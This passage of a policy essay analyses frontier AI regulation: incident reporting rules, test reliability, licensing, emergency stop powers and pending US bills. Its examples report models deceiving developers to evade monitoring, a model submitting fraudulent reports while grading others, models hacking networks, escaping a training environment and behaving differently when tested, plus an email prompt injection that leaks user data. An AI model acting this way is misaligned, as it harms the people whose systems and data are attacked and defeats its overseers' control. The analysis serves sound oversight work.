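- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

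OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in at the Medicare portal to California, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights either until somebody got hurt, and by then the thieves might have made many copies.

Deception counts even if it injures no one, so that category is the most useful for catching a problem early. It sensibly excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, since companies would otherwise have a reason to stop running those tests. The case of the model that tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading other models might qualify. But the model's behavior would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and someone working for the developer would be the first to judge whether it did.

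A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If the Medicare break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had told California on the day it told the Australian agency, the report would have come 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, two weeks late. The 54 days between the break-in and that record would not have counted, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it gives companies no added reason to look for incidents, and it slightly discourages a company that expects to find one.

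Warner's bill would have allowed 30 days for most incidents. If that period also began at discovery, OpenAI's 29 days would have met the deadline by one day.

The EU's rules are stricter about some incidents. The Code of Practice asks for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured. But the rules are weaker for some models, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers who follow the Code will start assessing a model before then if they intend to sell it in Europe. A model that nobody plans to sell may not be covered at all, and the Hugging Face breach came mostly from such a model.

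Of all these measures, the Joint Commitment covers training most clearly, but no one can enforce it.

### Whether information leads to action

A developer can test a model honestly and still miss a rare danger. Suppose a model breaks into someone's computer once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-ins, and may truthfully report that it found none. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will break into about ten computers daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, the developer would need to test it on about 300,000 tasks. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is optimistic because models can often tell the difference.

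A developer can also meet its obligations by promising very little. SB 53 lists the subjects a safety plan must cover but doesn't specify how safe the model must be. The state can penalise a company that promises to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of risk and then carries on, but it will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise merely to consider suitable precautions. The penalty for failing to follow a plan therefore gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

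Publishing plans helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and criticize the weak ones. After Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, critics used the decision against it just before it sold shares to the public. This may have embarrassed Anthropic, but SB 53 lets a company weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and explains why.

The American fines are tiny compared with what safety can cost. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes or so. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. If monitoring costs what OpenAI estimates, a company that promised to monitor $1 billion of computing work and didn't would save about $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum penalty. A company might still keep its promise for other reasons,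 such as concern for safety or fear of bad publicity.

Sometimes people inside the company already know about the risk. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before the Hugging Face breach, and that executives had called for faster testing. If this is accurate, another internal risk assessment might have made no difference. Those concerns might have had more effect if the company had been required to report them to someone who didn't share its deadlines.

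An outside auditor could be that person, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. AI auditors who compete for work from half a dozen companies could be tempted to keep their inspections light, as cyber insurers did. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends combining developers' own tests with independent assessors and government testing, and having outsiders look more closely as the risk grows. Microsoft's support for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models is more notable because it sells AI itself. A government laboratory doesn't need the developer's business, and it may have secret information about weapons that no private auditor could obtain.

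Disclosure also exposes honest companies to lawsuits. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach and now faces a class action over it. A company that said nothing about a similar accident might never have to defend itself. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Companies may report more freely, but customers and journalists won't learn which company had the accident, so they can't put pressure on it.

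### Building the evidence for stronger rules

Schwarcz and Wolff think California was wise to focus on reporting anyway. They admit that regulators, like insurers, don't yet know which safeguards to demand. But mandatory reports would show both insurers and governments which accidents happen and which precautions work. They regret that the United States left this to the market in computer security. In their view, compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier, and everyone would now know much more about which defences work.

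Collecting reports in one place can reveal a pattern that no single company would see. Suppose five developers use the same training method, and it causes an average of one serious escape per developer each year, at random times. Each developer has only about a 26% chance of seeing two or more escapes in a year, so most will see none, or one that they can dismiss as bad luck. A regulator that hears about every escape has a 96% chance of seeing at least two, and will probably see about five. It can then start asking what the companies have in common.

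The events of 2026 give this argument some support. The Joint Commitment's promise to stop models from hacking followed a series of disclosures about models that had hacked, and Senator Andy Kim cited the companies' disclosures when he spoke in favour of Warner's bill. Neither response has achieved much yet, but there might have been no response without the disclosures.

However, most of those disclosures were voluntary, and few of the incidents would have met SB 53's definition. If the purpose of the law is to gather evidence, it should collect reports of near misses, because there are many more of them than disasters. A legislature could require a report whenever a model gets into an outside computer without permission, even if it does no damage. Companies already investigate such cases, so reporting them to the state would add little work. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating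 its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not its definition of an incident.

Better reporting would still help only if small accidents came before large ones and someone had the power to respond. If a developer told California that one of its models was likely to escape, officials could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 would not let any of them stop the training run.

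## Permission before training or release, and powers to stop

A legislature has several ways to let officials stop a training run, and they differ mainly in how easily the state can refuse permission.

Mandatory access gives the state the least power. The developer has to let government testers use a model for a set period before release, but can release it afterwards whatever they find. Corrective orders let officials require a company to fix a particular fault they find, such as poor security around the weights. An emergency stop lets them halt a model's training, use or release for a limited time if they think it poses a serious and immediate danger. Under an approval system, a company can't release a model, or perhaps even train it, until officials agree. A developer's licence applies to the company, so the state can refuse to let it build frontier models at all, or withdraw the licence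 and end all of that work at once.

A licence can be less of a burden than a requirement to get approval for each model. A licensed company might release ten models without asking anyone, while a company that needs approval for each one has to ask ten times.

| Power | What happens if officials do nothing | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access | The release goes ahead | Nobody |
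| Corrective order | The work continues | The government |
| Emergency stop | The work continues | The government |
| Approval of a model | The model stays unreleased | The developer |
| Licence for a developer | The company can't start | The developer |

If officials are slow, short of staff or unsure, the company carries on under the first three powers and waits under the last two. Requiring the developer to make the case helps when the developer knows far more about the model than the government does, because it has to share what it knows to get permission. But no developer can prove that a model will never do something terrible. It takes about 300,000 test tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. A law that requires approval therefore has to say how much evidence is enough.

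### The case for asking permission

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made one of the earliest detailed cases for licensing. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that might have needed the licences. The paper argues that regulating only sensitive uses of AI, such as policing or running a power grid, is inadequate because of three problems.

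They call one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but individual abilities can appear suddenly. Early language models, for instance, abruptly became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi, although researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Other abilities appear only after release. Users found that they got better answers by telling a model to reason step by step, and a model can do more when someone connects it to a search engine or trains it on new examples. A regulator that supervised only hospitals and power companies wouldn't know in advance which of a model's many other users would discover something dangerous.

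The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably prevent a released model from doing harm. Attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. For example, an email might look innocent to its human reader but contain instructions for an AI assistant to leak that person's data. Developers also can't design a safeguard against an ability they don't know the model has.

The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, so far more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

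Each problem makes the others worse. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and thousands of people have copies by the time someone does, punishing the developer won't get the copies back. This is true whether the developer is kind or cruel. Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow systems, such as one designed to find the most poisonous molecules, partly because their developers intend or at least foresee the harm and so are easier to hold liable. With general-purpose models, the developer's state of mind is a much weaker basis for liability.

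Anderljung and colleagues conclude that companies may need a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps one to develop it. They note that unreleased models can be stolen, that companies use models internally and try them on small groups before official release, and that a company might use a model to create other products without ever releasing it. The Hugging Face breach has since made this argument much stronger. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its weights, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. American law already requires something similar of people who fly experimental aircraft or keep certain dangerous germs and toxins.

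They also argued that licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023. The evidence of danger is much stronger now, because models have broken into a hardened test network and, without being asked, into real organisations. It is harder to say whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate, because the binding ones are so new.

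In a September 2026 letter to senators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for compulsory safety standards set by the government and independent examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". They did not ask for licences, which would let officials prevent a release by refusing permission. Officials could enforce standards like these with fines, but only after a violation.

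### How good the test has to be

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval and two are dangerous. The official test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it blocks 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so fewer than one in six blocked models are dangerous.

The test blocks about 5.4 safe models for every dangerous one, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model costs society more than about 5.4 times as much as blocking a safe one. If wrongly blocking a model costs $1 billion in lost benefits, missing a dangerous one would have to cost more than $5.4 billion. This ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only one model in 500 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 55.

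A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as wrongly blocking a safe model, so the test is easily worth using. But at those stakes, blocking every model without testing would be better still. The models that pass the test include, on average, 0.2 dangerous ones and 88.2 safe ones, or 441 safe models for every dangerous one. Blocking those 441 would cost less than half as much as missing the dangerous one.

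A test is therefore the best policy only when the loss from missing a danger falls within a certain range. The table gives that range for three tests, as a multiple of the loss from wrongly blocking a safe model.

| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Better than allowing everything above | Worse than blocking everything above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 5.4 | 441 |
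| Weak | 50% | 30% | 29.4 | 68.6 |
| Worthless | 50% | 50% | 49 | 49 |

High stakes are a reason to block models on thin evidence, but weak tests are a reason not to, because most of the blocked models will be safe and approval will be poor evidence that the others are. When the stakes are high and the tests are weak, the test results are of little use to officials, who are left to choose between letting everyone go ahead and stopping everyone. People who expect a catastrophe tend to want a moratorium, and people who don't tend to want no approval system at all. Better tests would give both groups more reason to accept something in between. Present tests are probably weaker than supporters of approval would like, since models can often detect when they are being tested.

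The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the block lasts. Suppose officials give every flagged model a second, equally accurate test and refuse only those that fail both. If the two tests are independent, officials will refuse 1.62 dangerous models and 0.98 safe ones on average. Refusal is then justified if missing a dangerous model does at least 0.6 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one, leaving aside the harm from delay. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other. Still, the benefit of retesting is a good reason to prefer a temporary stop to a permanent refusal when the first evidence is weak.

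### What drug approval teaches

People often call an approval system for AI models an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug approval shows that a government can make a rich industry run expensive tests before it sells anything. The agency's rule for starting human trials is also a useful example for AI development. An American company must apply to the agency before first giving an experimental drug to people, and can normally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule for large training runs would let officials stop a run without making every developer wait for explicit approval.

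The comparison is poor in other ways. Patients take the same substance that the trial tested, but a model's abilities change whenever someone gives it a new tool or trains it further. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, so doctors can count the side effects in a few thousand volunteers. A model that behaved well in a million conversations might still help one person to kill thousands of others, and a trial of ordinary users would probably not reveal that danger.

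Drug regulators have also had an incentive to refuse too often, and AI regulators would share it. An official who approves something dangerous may be blamed by name, but if the official wrongly refuses something useful, the people who would have benefited probably never find out. Some of the resulting caution is desirable when a catastrophe is possible, but it could also delay a model that would have helped defenders fix their software.

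### Knowledge, incumbents and politics

An approval system needs officials who understand what they are approving. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who know much less than the companies may end up serving the industry's interests, which is called regulatory capture. They suggest waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated, rotating officials between jobs, and using independent experts. These would help, but capture is unusually likely in frontier AI because the field has only five to ten companies, and they will pay a lot to hire officials who are good at testing frontier models.

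Licensing can also protect companies that already have licences. Suppose preparing applications and satisfying inspectors costs $30 million a year. That would add 0.3% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 30% to those of a newcomer that spends $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues propose that governments help smaller developers with these costs. Exempting smaller companies would be simpler, but it would also exempt any that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

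The most serious objection is that a government could use approval to reward its friends and punish its critics. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that an approval agency would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. He thinks the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to express opinions.

In China, one procedure can serve as both a safety check and a means of political control. Under the country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch. The same measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". They don't apply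 to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so the rules can tightly control what chatbots write while leaving training and internal use largely unregulated.

The United States has no law requiring approval of AI models, but in June 2026 its government restricted access to two. According to Londoño, when Anthropic decided to expand access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Londoño writes that the government acted after another company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials, who had assured the company that it was safe. After weeks of private talks, the government lifted the controls, and Fable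 returned with stricter safeguards.

Londoño is a critic of the policy, and his account doesn't show that the motive was political. A reported weakness in a model that is good at hacking might well justify a pause, but outsiders can't judge whether this one did. He complains that nobody knows why the models were too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough, and that the justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation. If the government had published its reasons and Anthropic had been able to appeal, we might know whether the pause was a sensible precaution or an abuse of power.

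So the Fable case is weaker evidence against approval laws than it first appears. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes the executive order that set up voluntary testing as an express rejection of mandatory licensing, yet the government blocked the models within the same month. Londoño himself calls the result somehow worse than formal licensing. He still dislikes approval systems like the FDA's, but he grants that their decisions rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks, that they are somewhat predictable and that Congress oversees them. He wants Congress to write a statute that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on officials.

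President Trump, by contrast, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). This raises the bad principal problem again, with a president in place of a developer. Even someone who trusts this president completely should want limits on these powers, because the next president will inherit them.

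The White House has also made informal requests about releases. Londoño mentions that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the administration. Delaying a release does not restrict internal tests, such as those in which agents running GPT-5.6 Sol helped cause the Hugging Face breach.

### The proposals before Congress

Senator Mark Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked in September, would give the government access to frontier models but no explicit right to refuse their release. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would see each model at least 45 days before release, Roll Call reports. Running 300,000 test tasks in that time would mean about 6,700 a day, which is feasible if computers can do the grading. The board would also set enforceable technical standards and security controls. A strict enough standard could work much like an approval requirement, since releasing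 a model that didn't meet it would be illegal. Cruz said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

Senator Josh Hawley wants both compulsory testing and liability. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley argued in the Washington Post that models should have to go through national security testing before deployment, and said he planned a separate bill to make AI companies liable. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, it would ban developers from deploying a covered system unless they comply with the programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, though complying with the programme is different from passing its tests. The text on congress.wiki leaves standards, certification and licensing to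 a later plan, which would draw on the test results.

That order makes sense if present tests are weak, because it gives officials time to improve them before anyone's product depends on the result. Adding liability also fits Shavell's reasons for using both approaches. Tests will miss some faults, and a company that might have to pay for them has a reason to keep looking after its model passes. For harms too large for any company to pay for, though, Hawley's proposal would depend almost entirely on tests before deployment, and a model that escaped during training might never be tested.

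The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would license the independent verification organisations that inspect developers, but not the developers themselves. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations, which could examine its records at any time. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

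The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for each order and say what the company must do to have it lifted. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

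These limits address most of Londoño's complaints about the Fable case. The July version also bars the government from using any other federal power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have prevented the use of export controls, but an administration could try to avoid it by giving another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

Even a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would notice the penalty for disobeying an order, which could reach $10 million per violation per day, or about 7% of its daily revenue. Deliberate disobedience would be a crime, so intent would matter under this part of the Act, but only after the government had told the company to stop. The government would base the order itself on the danger, however good the company's motives.

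The July version would also require more reporting than California does. A company would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the government could still act only on large events. An emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at the Medicare portal would have fallen far below that threshold. The summary also describes a power for the regulator to raise the thresholds of size and computing power for coverage, but none to lower them if dangerous models become cheap to build.

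Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the new version guarantees inspectors "embedded access", treats federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, and adds civil penalties for near misses. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The effect of the near-miss penalties will depend heavily on their wording, because companies would report more near misses if they were penalized for hiding them, but would have another reason to keep quiet if they were penalized for having them.

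Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. It goes further than the other three proposals because it includes government tests before internal deployment and possible limits on the inputs to frontier development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, are still asking experts for comments on the text.

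| Proposal | Before release | During training and internal use | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner bill | 45 days' government access | Safety plans and security controls | Through enforceable standards |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Compulsory testing | Little until deployment | No deployment without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Published report on risks | Inspectors with continuing access to the largest developers | Emergency orders of 45 and then 90 days |
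| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Government testing | Testing before internal deployment, and possible limits on inputs | Emergency authority |

None of these is law, and the Republican leadership hasn't committed to passing any of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that AI companies could regulate themselves, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The concern about China is a reasonable objection to stopping all American developers for a long time, but a much weaker one to a 45-day order that applies to one model.

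California may act first. Bureau of AI reports that recommendations the state published in November include independent testing at every stage from training onwards, an emergency power to order an immediate shutdown, and a power to limit how far AI systems improve themselves. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

### When an emergency stop would work

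Bureau of AI says that phrases like "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement and that nobody has specified what evidence would meet them. The FRONTIER Act is more precise about the size of the harm, but it requires only a "foreseeable, material risk" and gives no probability. An official who thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths wouldn't know from this wording whether to act, and a company's lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether that risk qualifies.

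A law could instead list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting out of its test environment or copying its own weights. Officials could then act quickly, and courts could easily check whether they had the authority to. But the escape at OpenAI in September would have met the first condition, and OpenAI considered it minor. A sensible law would have such events trigger a modest response, like halting the run and reporting to the regulator. It would reserve the power to suspend all of a company's frontier work for cases where officials can explain why the danger is greater.

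Even with a clear trigger, an official order would be too slow for some accidents. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the September run after a monitoring alert, and inspectors under the FRONTIER Act would have up to 72 hours just to refer a case. An emergency order is better suited to a danger noticed before it becomes acute, for example if inspectors find that a company is about to resume training without fixing a known gap in its network. For faster accidents, the company needs its own way to stop a model. A House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

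An order to stop also works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, officials have to decide before publication whether to refuse permission.
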